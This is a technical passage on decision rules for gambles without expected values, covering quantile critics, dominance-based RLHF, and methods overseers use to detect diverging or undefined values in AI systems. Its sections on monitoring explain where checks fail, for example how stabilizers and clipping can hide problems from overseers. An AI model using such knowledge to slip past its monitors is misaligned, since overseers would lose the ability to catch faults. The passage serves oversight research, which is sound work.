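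### Simulating both options with the same draws

Simulating both plans with the same random draws applies Colyvan's rule only if the draws stay matched, which can be hard to arrange. Many simulators take random numbers from a single list, in order. If one plan includes a detour that uses an extra number, every later event in that plan gets a different number than the same event gets in the other plan. The two plans then behave like games played with separate coins, and their extreme payoffs no longer cancel. To prevent this, the programmer can give each source of chance its own list of random numbers.

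The same method can match payoffs by rank. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and looks up each option's payoff at that point on its quantile function. For the two bets on Smith's coin, this gives the right average difference even though the choice of bet changes the probability of tails. Meacham notes that this kind of dependence isn't a problem for causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause. The simulator avoids the problem similarly, because the choice of bet doesn't affect its draws.

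Like Colyvan's rule, paired simulation can't settle a choice that changes the risk of extinction. It also needs a model of the world, because a delivery robot that takes the left road never finds out how the right road would have gone in the same traffic. If the robot learns its model from experience, the model's errors cancel only when they affect both options equally.

### What a distribution-learning critic can represent

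Some critics learn the whole distribution of the discounted total reward, which can exist even when its expected value doesn't. Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel (2022), in *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation*, give the exact condition for this distribution to exist in tasks with finitely many situations and actions. The logarithm of the reward's size, counted as zero for sizes below 1, must have a finite expected value in every situation the program can keep returning to. Even the Aquila game easily meets this condition.

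If every step gives an independent Agnesi reward and the discount factor is 0.99, the total follows the same curve, stretched 100 times. Half of all totals lie between −100 and 100, so a critic has something definite to learn, but the total still has no expected value. Discounting also doesn't thin the tails. With Aquila rewards, a formula from Gerstenberg and colleagues implies that the total is about 200 times as likely as a single reward to exceed any very high level.

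A computer can't store every detail of a distribution. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that categorical critics such as C51 fix the possible totals and learn the probability of each. Quantile critics instead learn the totals at fixed probabilities. With 128 quantiles, for example, the critic learns the totals that lie 1/256, 3/256 and so on up to 255/256 of the way up the distribution, and averages them to get its value estimate.

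Extreme rewards don't distort these critics' estimates as they do those of ordinary critics. To learn the 90th percentile of total reward, a program with a step size of 0.1 raises its estimate by 0.09 whenever a target lands above it and lowers it by 0.01 whenever one lands below. The estimate settles when a tenth of the targets land above it. A target of a million raises the estimate by the same 0.09 as a target just above it.

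Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) proved in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that this method converges when a program stores its estimates in a table and rewards have a finite mean, even if their variance is infinite. By contrast, *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) gives an example in which ordinary value learning failed to converge on rewards with a finite mean and infinite variance. The rewards had a tail index of 1.4, meaning that the chance of a reward above x falls roughly like 1/x^1.4.

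Quantile critics can be more accurate than ordinary critics even when only the average is needed. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, compared the two methods on nine small tasks, using 128 quantiles and 1,000 updates. The quantile critic had smaller errors when rewards followed an exponential distribution and when only the movement between situations was random. The ordinary critic was far better when nothing was random. The heaviest-tailed rewards in the comparison were exponential, and their tails are much lighter than the Agnesi game's.

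Averaging a limited number of quantiles introduces its own error. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's worst-case bound on this error is 78 with 128 quantiles and 1 with 10,000. The error goes to zero as the number of quantiles grows, provided the rewards have a finite mean.

The average can depend heavily on the number of quantiles when a gamble has no finite expected value. The table shows the value a critic would output for a single payoff if it had learned every quantile exactly.

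| Quantiles | St. Petersburg | Pasadena | Aquila | Aquila with good futures 10 per cent more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 9 to 11 | 0.51 | 0 | 21 |
| 256 | 10 to 12 | 0.86 | 0 | 41 |
| 512 | 11 to 13 | 0.55 | 0 | 82 |

At a price of 0.70, a program with 256 quantiles would buy a Pasadena ticket, and one with 128 or 512 would decline. The St. Petersburg entries are ranges because the top quantile isn't unique. With 128 quantiles, the top quantile's level is 255/256, which is exactly the probability of winning 256 or less. Any number from 256 to the next prize, 512, is therefore a valid value for that quantile, and a critic could converge to any of them.

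The average is much like Wilkinson's invariant value with a fixed cut, since it gives little weight to outcomes beyond the lowest and highest quantiles. This is why the value of the symmetric Aquila game is 0 and the value of the tilted one keeps growing.

Adding quantiles also has drawbacks. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the program has more numbers to learn and that the outermost levels move towards 0 and 1. In the Aquila game with 100 quantiles, the top one is about 6,800, and a 1 per cent error in it changes the value estimate by 0.7. With 1,000 quantiles, the top one is about 680,000, and a 1 per cent error changes the estimate by 7. A program starting from zero with a step size of 0.1 would also need at least 6.8 million updates to reach 680,000.

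These errors matter when a program compares two options by subtracting their quantiles level by level. If it learns each option's quantiles separately, the errors don't cancel, and with Aquila payoffs they could easily hide a bonus of 1.

### Training towards dominance

The same quantiles allow a rough test of stochastic dominance, in which one option's value must be at least as high as the other's at every quantile. But with 128 quantiles, the test misses any disaster with a probability below 1/256. An option that usually returns one unit more but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a million would pass the test.

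*Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses actions by a weaker test, second-order dominance. For every payoff level, the chosen action's expected shortfall below that level must be no larger than the alternative's. A sure 1 passes this test against an even chance of 0 or 2, although neither dominates the other in the ordinary sense, so the rule makes the agent somewhat risk-averse. The test still leaves some pairs of actions unranked. The Pasadena game is also a problem because its expected shortfall is infinite at every level. To rank Altadena above it, a program would have to subtract one game's terms from the other's before adding them up, as Colyvan does.

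*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) uses dominance as a training target for language models. The method starts with one set of answers that people preferred and another that they rejected. Each answer has an implied reward, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a reference model. The method sorts each set of rewards from lowest to highest, pairs them in that order, and applies a larger penalty the less the preferred answer leads in each pair. For example, if the preferred answers have rewards of 3, −1 and 2 and the rejected ones have 0, 1 and −2, the sorted pairs are −1 and −2, 2 and 0, and 3 and 1, and the preferred answer has the higher reward in each.

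The researchers tested the method on Merlinite-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers, the method raised its score from 17.1 to 31.3 per cent. Three other training methods raised it to between 24.9 and 27.7 per cent. Results on six other benchmarks were mostly close.

This is good evidence that the method improves answers, but the resulting model doesn't choose by dominance. The dominance holds between two sets of training examples, and the model doesn't compare distributions when it answers a question. The theory also assumes bounded rewards, so it wouldn't cover the Pasadena game.

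*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses dominance to limit harmful answers. A cost model scores the harm in each answer. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, keeps the average cost below a limit, which can still allow rare but very harmful answers. The new method compares the trained model's distribution of costs with that of the model before this stage of training. It adds up the improvements across all quantiles and requires the total to reach a set threshold (10 in the experiments). Developers can give more weight to improvements among the most harmful answers.

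The requirement is weaker than dominance because the total leaves out quantiles that get worse. Suppose every answer originally had a cost of 0. A model that lowers the cost by 25 for half of its answers and raises it to 100 for a tenth of them still scores 12.5 and passes. Chittepu and colleagues report that these increases at individual quantiles typically shrink towards zero during training, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this. If the total also subtracted the increases, with equal weights, it would be Meacham's rank-matched relative expectation, which for ordinary distributions is the difference in average cost.

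One experiment used seven sets of weights to train seven versions of a model with 3 billion parameters. According to the cost model, 55 per cent of the starting model's answers were safe, compared with 93 per cent after Safe RLHF. Five of the seven versions exceeded 93 per cent. The best, which counted only the most harmful answers, reached 97 per cent, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. The version with equal weights reached 92 per cent, and one that concentrated on a single quantile reached 88 per cent, with large differences between runs. Three versions, including the one that reached 97 per cent, were less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model.

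The cost model had also guided the training, so a test with a different judge is more informative. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated one tail-weighted version better than Safe RLHF on 28 per cent of prompts and worse on 20 per cent. It rated the version with equal weights better than Safe RLHF on 38 per cent and worse on 40 per cent. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from giving more weight to the worst answers.

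Separate tests for helpfulness and harm could also miss an increase in answers that are both unhelpful and harmful. A language model could produce more of these answers while its overall shares of helpful and harmless answers stay the same. Separate tests for coffee and quiet miss the worse risk at one of Russell's two cafés for the same reason.

### Training without a critic

Developers often train language models without an explicit critic. In group-relative training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. Training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The best-known version, GRPO, also divides each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation.

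A single extreme score can distort the whole group. Suppose eight answers should score 1 through 8, but the reward model mistakenly gives the last one a million.

| Answer's score | Adjusted score in the ordinary group | Adjusted score after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.38 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.38 |
| 7 | 1.09 | −0.38 |
| 8, or 1,000,000 after the mistake | 1.53 | 2.65 |

Training now discourages the answer that scored 7 as strongly as the one that scored 1. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the damage, since no answer in a group of eight can get an adjusted score above 2.65. Without the division, each of the other seven answers would get about −125,000. Chittepu and colleagues used a related method that compares each answer with the average of the others. They generated two answers per prompt, so each answer's adjusted score was its own score minus the other's.

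Comparing answers with one another only partly resembles relative expectation, because each gamble an answer leads to gets its own random draws, so large payoffs don't cancel. Replacing scores with their rank in the group would remove the effect of the million but also change the goal. An answer that always scores 1 would usually outrank one that scores 100 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0, although the second averages 10. None of this matters when a checker marks each answer only right or wrong, because the scores are then bounded.

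A developer could instead train a language model to recognize a gamble without an expected value and explain why no single number describes it. The hard part is getting the model to do this with unfamiliar gambles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) provides indirect evidence from experiments on older Anthropic models. A model trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

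Teaching a model why the order in which terms are added changes the total might therefore work better than drilling it on the Pasadena game. But ethical conduct is very different from infinite sums, so the developer would have to test the model on games that were not in the training data.

### Choosing in a value gap

Relative expectation and dominance leave many pairs of options unranked, so a system that follows them needs a further instruction for those cases, such as to keep its current plan, take a safe default or ask a person.

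Keeping the current plan takes little computation and prevents pointless switching. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) builds this into a training method that keeps the current policy unless a new one passes a dominance test by a set margin. The drawback is that the result depends on where the agent starts. For example, an agent guided by dominance that already holds a Pasadena ticket would refuse to sell it for a million.

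A safe default is predictable, and designers can study its effects in advance. It works well for a warehouse robot that can stop, but stopping isn't safe for a car on a motorway. If the agent uses the default whenever an expected value is undefined, anyone could also halt it by convincing it that there was a one in a billion chance of a Pasadena game. The agent should therefore try relative expectation or dominance first, because these rules can cancel a risk that both options share.

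Asking a person makes most sense when the gap comes from something the designers left open, such as how much the far future should count. It helps less with the Pasadena game, whose value philosophers still dispute. An agent that finds gaps everywhere would ask constantly, but designers can reduce the number of questions by settling general matters once, such as the scale of a utility function. They should also make the request automatic, because if the agent compared asking with its other actions by expected value, a tiny chance of a Pasadena game would leave the value of asking undefined too.

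For small, reversible choices, keeping the current plan seems good enough. For large or irreversible ones, the agent should ask, and take the safe default while it waits.

### Can others exploit the gaps?

An agent that may choose either option when its values don't rank them can lose money. For example, it could swap 101 units for a Pasadena ticket, then swap the ticket for 100 units. If a trader keeps offering both swaps, lowering each price by one unit every round, the agent may have only 1 unit left after a hundred rounds.

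An agent that keeps its current plan in every gap avoids this, because it never makes the first swap. But it can still end up worse off than necessary. Suppose a fair coin decides what the agent holds and what someone then offers in exchange.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds | A Pasadena ticket | 100 |
| It can swap this for | 101 | An Altadena ticket |

Dominance can't rank either swap, so the agent keeps what it has. Before the toss, this policy gives it an even chance of a Pasadena ticket or 100. Always swapping would give it an even chance of an Altadena ticket or 101, which is better by the agent's own dominance rule.

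An agent with a fixed price for the Pasadena ticket would never refuse both swaps. It would swap on heads if its price were below 101, and on tails if its price were above 99, because an Altadena ticket is worth one unit more. A critic of incomplete preferences can therefore argue that an agent under pressure to avoid such losses will come to act as if everything had a price.

The best reply is that the agent can choose a policy before the toss and rule out only the one that refuses both swaps. It can still swap on heads, on tails or on both, so it doesn't need a price for the ticket. Following the policy also never forces it to take something it considers worse, because it may choose either option in a gap. By contrast, if Lin stuck to a plan for her St. Petersburg tickets, she could have to choose an option she had come to consider worse.

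The reply depends on the agent foreseeing the offers, since it can't plan for both swaps if it learns of each only when it happens. An agent can stop the trader with the tickets by refusing anything worse than what it has already given up, but it may still miss a gain. If it holds 100 and refuses to swap it for a Pasadena ticket, it can't take a later offer of 101 for that ticket.

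## How overseers could detect undefined or diverging values

A fallback rule or safe default helps only if someone notices that the system needs it. That job falls to overseers, who are responsible for watching the system and stopping or correcting it. They can prove that some value estimates are wrong and can sometimes tell early that a critic is likely to diverge. Establishing whether a gamble has an expected value at all is harder, because no amount of data can settle that without further assumptions.

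### Comparing estimates with what is possible

The simplest test is to compare a critic's estimates with the maximum possible value, given the rewards and the discount factor. Van Hasselt and colleagues did this at regular intervals during their Atari runs, checking the largest absolute estimate against a maximum of 100. The average estimate can stay below the maximum even when some estimates far exceed it. If 1 per cent of a critic's estimates are 5,000 and the rest are 10, the average is about 60.

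The cap must account for everything that enters the target. SAC, for example, adds a bonus to the reward when a program varies its actions, so its cap must allow for the largest possible bonus. If the rewards have no known limit, overseers have no cap to test against.

An estimate can pass this test and still be badly wrong, because the values a program can reach are usually far below the cap. Overseers can catch more errors by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each situation and comparing the total with the critic's earlier prediction. With a discount factor of 0.99, they have to wait a few hundred steps to make this comparison.

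Single returns are noisy, so overseers should compare average predictions with average returns. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 independent returns has a standard error of 2, and a gap of 10 between the averages is very unlikely to be due to chance. The returns must come from the policy that the critic is evaluating, because a program that sometimes explores at random will earn less than a correct estimate for its preferred actions. The check also covers only actions the program has taken, so a program that learns from fixed records can't be checked this way until someone lets it act.

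Checking for non-numeric values takes almost no computation, but it detects divergence very late. It would have caught none of the runaway estimates in the Atari study.

### Early warning from a critic's growth

Bu and colleagues studied whether overseers can tell early in training which critics will fail. They made 612 training runs on five simulated robot tasks with SAC and TD3, using between 2 and 16 updates per observation. A training guard checked the critic after every update and stopped the run if the critic's loss passed 10⁸, the average size of its estimates passed a million, or either measure became non-numeric.

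The guard stopped 157 runs, 155 of them because the loss reached its limit. The loss is the squared error summed over two critics, so a loss of 10⁸ means a typical error of about 7,000 in each. The loss usually reached its limit while the average estimate was still in the hundreds of thousands. No run produced non-numeric values, so checking only for those would have missed every failure.

The warning signal is how fast the average value estimate grows, on a logarithmic scale, between steps 5,000 and 15,000. The main tests used Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and Ant, a four-legged one, with four updates per observation. At that setting, some runs failed within 80,000 steps and others didn't, although they differed only in their random seeds.

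| | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the guard stopped by step 80,000 | 31 of 64 | 11 of 32 |
| Concordance between early growth and time of failure | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Typical further growth between step 15,000 and failure | 122-fold | 389-fold |
| How well dormant units separate failing runs from the rest (0.5 is chance) | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Concordance is the share of pairs of runs in which the one with faster early growth failed first, and random guessing would score 0.5. The signal ranks runs accurately at least 18,000 steps before any of them fail. It works best for the earliest failures, with a concordance of 0.96 among Walker2d pairs in which one run failed by step 40,000.

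Dormant units, the parts of a network whose output stays at or near zero, predicted failure no better than chance, though many researchers watch for them. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, critics with more than three quarters of their units dormant kept learning, and their value estimates stayed in the hundreds.

A good ranking doesn't show when a run will fail. Extending the early growth of the value estimates as a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicted failure on Walker2d about 32,000 steps too soon, because the growth slows down. This slowdown fits Yue and colleagues' finding that Adam makes estimates grow as a power of the number of steps. The size of the estimates at step 15,000 predicted failure about as well as their growth rate did, so overseers could compare their size across runs at the same step.

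Bu and colleagues then used the signal to stop runs at step 15,000. On Walker2d, their rule correctly stopped 22 runs, which saved 924,109 steps, and wrongly stopped 6. They counted each wrong stop as a loss of the full 80,000-step budget, which left a net saving of 444,109 steps, or 9.9 per cent of the total. A similar rule based on dormant units lost about 261,000 steps.

These results come from critics that the researchers deliberately made unstable, with very wide layers and no normalization. With standard-sized networks and smaller batches on Walker2d, the guard stopped none of 24 runs, even at 16 updates per observation, whereas it stopped all ten with the large networks. For TD3, the forecast was no better than chance.

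Overseers also have to set the threshold for stopping a run separately for each task. Lowering the best Walker2d threshold by 5 per cent turned the saving into a loss of about 152,000 steps. Using the Ant threshold on Walker2d would have stopped 57 of the 64 runs and lost 688,000 steps.

A change that prevents the alarm may not improve the system. In the trial where layer normalization prevented every failure, the median return in the 15 pairs of runs where neither critic failed was 85 with normalization and 252 without it.

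Overseers also need to decide what counts as failure. The Walker2d runs that survived to step 80,000 ended with a median estimate of about 104,000, while the median run's best recorded return was 449. Comparing estimates with actual returns would have flagged all 64 runs, because all had estimates above 10,000 at some point. Yet the runs that the guard stopped had learned about as well as the others, with a median best return of 486 compared with 424.

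Because the guard ends a run, nobody knows whether the critics it stopped would have recovered. Four Ant runs that it didn't stop peaked between about 8,000 and 70,000 and later fell to a few hundred. Such recoveries were rare in these experiments, but van Hasselt and colleagues saw many on Atari. The evidence therefore supports using early growth to decide which runs need attention, but it doesn't show that a critic can't recover once it crosses the guard's limits.

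### Estimating how heavy a tail is

Overseers have to examine the payoffs themselves to find out whether an expected value exists, because the average of a sample is always finite. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), this causes much confusion about infinite moments (averages of powers of the payoff; the first moment is the expected value).

The tail index, the exponent α in a tail that falls like 1/x^α, is more useful because gains with such a tail have a finite expected value only if α is above 1. Statisticians often use k = 1/α instead, so a larger k means a heavier tail, and the expected value is finite only if k is below 1.

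Hill's estimator calculates k from the largest payoffs in a sample. Suppose the four largest are 80, 40, 20 and 10. The estimator divides the first three by the fourth and averages the logarithms of the results:

k ≈ (ln 8 + ln 4 + ln 2)/3 = 1.39.

This suggests that the tail is too heavy for the expected value to exist, though four payoffs are far too few to rely on. *Subordinated Gaussian Random Fields* (2020) lists Hill's method and tests that repeatedly resample the data among the few available ways to check whether moments exist.

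A related diagnostic comes from importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. For example, an engineer might use rewards collected under an old policy to estimate the average reward under a new one. The method weights each reward by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and a few very large weights can dominate the estimate.

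Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a curve called a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights and read k from it. With 4,000 draws, they use about the largest 190. The estimate, written k̂, has these meanings:

| k̂ | Variance | Expected value | Practical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Finite | Finite | The average is usually reliable |
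| 0.5 to 0.7 | Infinite | Finite | The average is usable after smoothing the largest weights |
| 0.7 to 1 | Infinite | Finite | The average converges too slowly to be useful |
| 1 or more | Doesn't exist | Doesn't exist | There is nothing for the average to estimate |

Small samples need a stricter limit than 0.7. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives the limit for S draws as the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), which is 0.62 for 400 draws.

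The documentation for Stan, a statistical software package, applies the diagnostic to distributions whose tails are known. The last row below is for the Agnesi game.

| Distribution | True k | k̂ from 4,000 draws | k̂ from 400 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Student's t, 1.5 degrees of freedom | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
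| Agnesi game | 1 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

With 4,000 draws, the Agnesi payoffs had an average of 0.33 and a calculated standard error of 1.5. Both figures look ordinary, and only k̂ shows a problem. With 400 draws, k̂ was 0.95, so an overseer who took it literally would conclude that an expected value exists. But k̂ was still well above the limit of 0.62, which is reason enough not to trust the average.

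Overseers should estimate k separately for gains and losses. If k is clearly above 1 on only one side, the expected value is infinite. If k is clearly above 1 on both sides, the expected value is undefined. The Aquila game has k = 2 on both sides, so it would be easy to recognize from a large sample.

The Pasadena game is harder because it lies on the boundary, at k = 1. A gamble whose chance of paying more than x falls like 1/(x(log x)²) also has k = 1, but its expected value is finite, so no estimate of k could tell the two apart. The Pasadena payoffs also grow in jumps, so they don't follow the smooth curve that the diagnostic fits.

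Formal tests start from different hypotheses. *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) starts from the hypothesis that a moment is finite and tests for evidence against it. A 2016 test by Trapani, which *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) applies to company data, starts from the hypothesis that the moment is infinite. Trapani's approach seems better for safety because overseers need evidence that the moment is finite before they can dismiss the danger. However, it can still give false reassurance if the sample happens to contain no extreme values.

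### Why no sample can settle the question

Suppose an overseer has watched a gamble 1,000 times and seen only payoffs between −1 and 1. The gamble could still include a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion, which would raise its expected value by about 1,000. About 99.9 per cent of samples that size would contain no such win, so the observed payoffs can't rule it out.

Bahadur and Savage turned this observation into a theorem in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956). It applies to any family of gambles with finite expected values that includes gambles with every possible expected value and all mixtures of any two of its members. If a test of whether the expected value is zero gives a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time for every zero-value gamble in the family, then it detects a nonzero expected value at most 5 per cent of the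 time, however large that value is. An overseer could do as well by ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5 per cent of the time.

Estimating a range for the expected value doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016), Bahadur and Savage also showed that any method that always gives a finite range can be wrong with a probability as close to 1 as you like. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) illustrates the difficulty with a simple construction. For example, a gamble might pay about 144,000 with probability 0.0007 and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is 100, but half of all samples of 1,000 contain only zeros.

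The theorem concerns the size of an expected value that exists, but the same reasoning applies to whether one exists. If the unseen one-in-a-million outcome is a ticket for the Pasadena game, the gamble's expected value is undefined, and the sample will probably contain no sign of that. Data also cannot prove that a value is undefined. An Aquila game that pays nothing beyond 10³⁰ in either direction has an expected value of 0, and no realistic sample would distinguish it from the full game.

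Assumptions about the payoffs make inference possible again, but *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) points out that data can't show whether those assumptions hold. The assumptions have to come from knowledge of how the payoffs arise, such as a contract that limits losses or a physical limit on speed.

A limit on one side is already useful. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, study payoffs that can't be negative but have no known upper limit. They prove the validity of a test of whether the expected value is above 1. From payoffs x₁, x₂ and so on, the overseer calculates the product

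(1 − t + tx₁)(1 − t + tx₂)(1 − t + tx₃)…

and chooses the t between 0 and 1 that makes it largest. One divided by that maximum is a valid p-value, meaning that if the expected value is at most 1, the chance of a result of 0.05 or less is at most 5 per cent. Ten payoffs of 2 give a largest product of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the p-value is about 0.001.

This kind of test can set a lower limit on what a gamble is worth, but not an upper one. If there is a known limit on losses, the expected value must still be either finite or plus infinity, rather than undefined, because the probability-weighted sum of the losses is finite.

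### What "Visible Tails" adds

Bandit algorithms face the same uncertainty about large rewards that haven't appeared yet. *Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes which assumption removes this difficulty.

Take any set of rewards with a total probability p, up to a chosen limit q, and suppose none of them has appeared yet. Let b be the part of the expected value they hide, measured relative to the overall mean, and let v be (1 − p) times the variance of the remaining rewards. The option is visible if, for every such set,

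b ≤ a√(pv),

where a is a fixed constant. After about 1/p tries, the square root is roughly the standard error of the average so far. The condition therefore limits the hidden part to a fixed number of standard errors, so a learner can allow for it.

A heavy tail can be easier to see than a light one. Overseers can compare two options after leaving out the largest 0.1 per cent of rewards from each.

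| Option | Variance | Hidden part, b | √(pv) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 10,000 with probability 0.001, otherwise 1 or −1 | Finite | 9.99 | 0.032 | 316 |
| Pays more than x with probability 1/x^1.5, for x above 1 | Infinite | 0.297 | 0.140 | 2.1 |

The second option has the heavier tail, but its moderately large rewards give a learner some warning of the very large ones, whereas a learner gets no warning of the first option's 10,000 reward before receiving it.

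Do and Nguyen show that an algorithm given a and q can keep its total regret proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, provided the best option is visible and all the options have finite means. Conversely, they prove that if a strategy has a fixed limit on how much it explores, and an option is too far from visible for that limit, the strategy's regret can grow like a power of the number of rounds. No strategy achieves logarithmic regret on every problem with a visible best option unless it is given a and q.

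This result assumes that every mean exists, so it doesn't help detect an undefined value. But overseers can use it to examine a system's surroundings more precisely, by asking whether rare outcomes give any warning before they happen as well as how heavy the tails are. The condition covers only hidden gains, since those are what mislead a bandit algorithm, so an overseer worried about disasters would have to apply the same idea to losses.

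### Value signals inside language models

A language model trained without a critic has no value estimate to compare with a cap, but researchers have found signals inside such models that resemble value estimates.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. The probe needed less than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer. When the researchers switched off these "value neurons" in one layer at a time, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics problems fell from 75 to 20 per cent. Switching off the same number of random neurons hardly changed the score. Other neurons tracked changes in the chance of success during an answer, much like the error in temporal-difference learning.

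Xu and colleagues call the evidence from these interventions preliminary, partly because some of the neurons they chose may matter only because their activity is unusually large. The signal also measures a probability, which always lies between 0 and 1. It could help an overseer spot an answer that is going wrong, but it can't show whether the gamble described in a question has an expected value.

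In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for signals of preference instead. They asked two models to choose between pairs of tasks, calculated a utility for each task from the choices, and trained a probe to predict those utilities. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Adding the probe's direction to Gemma's internal representation of one task and subtracting it from that of the other could raise the chance of Gemma choosing the first task from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

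This is strong evidence that Gemma's preference signal affects its choices, but an overseer would have to interpret the signal carefully. When Gemma was prompted to play an evil character, the same probe rated harmful tasks above benign ones, reversing its usual ranking. The method also gives every task a finite utility, so it would assign the Pasadena game a number even if the model had no consistent way to value it.

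A signal that is good for reading a model may be a poor tool for correcting it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. In another experiment, pushing models towards "unknown" made them decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when they were uncertain and wrong, but only 2 to 5 points more often when they were confident and wrong. A model that was confident in a meaningless expected value might be just as hard to correct.

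### An order test

Overseers can also look for signs of undefined or diverging values in a system's choices. One way is the order test, a new proposal that has not been tested experimentally. An overseer offers a model the Pasadena game at a price of 0.5 and lists the payoffs and probabilities in one of two orders, with a rule for continuing the list. If the model calculates an expected value by adding down the list, its answer will depend on the order.

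| Order of the list | Sum of the first 12 rows | Limit | Choice at a price of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of tosses | 0.65 | 0.69 | Buy |
| One gain, then two losses, and so on | 0.32 | 0.35 | Decline |

The game is the same whichever list of payoffs the model sees, so a model whose choice depends on the list has no stable value for the game. Someone could exploit this by repeatedly selling the model a ticket for 0.6 when the payoffs are listed in toss order and buying it back for 0.4 when the other list is shown.

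The agent's choice could also change simply because the top of the second list contains more losses, so the test needs a control game. If the payoffs are 2ⁿ/n² instead of 2ⁿ/n, with the same signs, the expected value is about 0.82 in any order. The first 12 rows sum to 0.82 in the first list and 0.79 in the second, so an agent that adds down the list should buy at a price of 0.63 in both cases.

| Pasadena game | Control game | Likely explanation |
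|---|---|---|
| Choice follows the order | Choice stays the same | The model adds the terms in the order given |
| Choice follows the order | Choice follows the order | The model is sensitive to how people present a gamble |
| Choice stays the same | Choice stays the same | The model uses a rule that doesn't depend on order, or a fixed habit |
| Choice varies, but not with the order | Choice stays the same | The model may be choosing freely in a value gap |

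Overseers should repeat each offer in separate conversations, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If the order had no effect, 100 offers in each order would produce a gap of 20 or more purchases less than 1 per cent of the time. Overseers should also swap the positions of "buy" and "decline", as Gilg and colleagues did with their pairs of tasks.

A capable model was probably trained on text about the Pasadena game and may reproduce the number 0.69 from memory. To guard against this, the overseer can change the story and multiply every payoff and the price by 7. Even then, a consistent choice doesn't prove that the model detected that the expected value is undefined, because a model that always declines unfamiliar bets would pass too. Asking the model to explain its choice would help, though the explanation may not match how it chose.

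### When stabilizers hide the problem

Methods that stabilize critics can also prevent these tests from working. If designers clip targets at the cap, a critic will seldom fail the cap test, and a critic with a fixed value range can never fail it. Agreement between critics with the same limits isn't reassuring either.

Stabilizers can also change which measure passes its limit first. In two of Bu and colleagues' Ant runs, which used a stabilizer that limited the size of each change to the network, the average estimate passed its limit of a million while the loss was still below its limit. In every other stopped run, the loss passed its limit first. Overseers may therefore need to change their limits after a stabilizer is added.

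Smoothing has a similar effect on tail diagnostics. In Stan's example, replacing the most extreme Agnesi payoffs with values from a fitted curve moved the average from 0.33 to 0.97 and reduced its calculated standard error from 1.5 to 0.80. The smoothed payoffs had a k̂ of 0.98, just low enough to suggest that an expected value exists. Overseers should therefore run tail diagnostics on the raw data.

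Overseers can also vary the limits and check whether the average payoff converges. The table shows the average Aquila payoff when every payoff outside the limits is replaced with the nearest limit.

| Range | Average | Average with the two limits swapped |
|---|---|---|
| −100 to 200 | 3.4 | −3.4 |
| −10,000 to 20,000 | 34 | −34 |
| −1 million to 2 million | 343 | −343 |

For an ordinary gamble, the average settles as the limits widen, but here it keeps growing, and its sign depends on which limit is further out. The Pasadena game would pass this test because it has a weak expectation. Because the test relies on a sample, it can't reveal payoffs that haven't occurred.

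All of this depends on overseers having records from before the stabilizers acted.

| Record | What overseers can check with it |
|---|---|
| The largest raw gains and losses, and the number and total of the rest | Tail index on each side, and the effect of moving the limits |
| The largest and average estimate at fixed steps | The cap test and early growth |
| Discounted returns, and the policy that earned them | Whether predictions match results |
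| How often a limit changed a reward, target or estimate | Whether a stabilizer is hiding a problem |
| The discount factor, reward limits, value range and number of quantiles | Whether a choice depends on a setting |
| The exact wording of each offer to a language model, and its reply | Whether the order of a list affects its choices |

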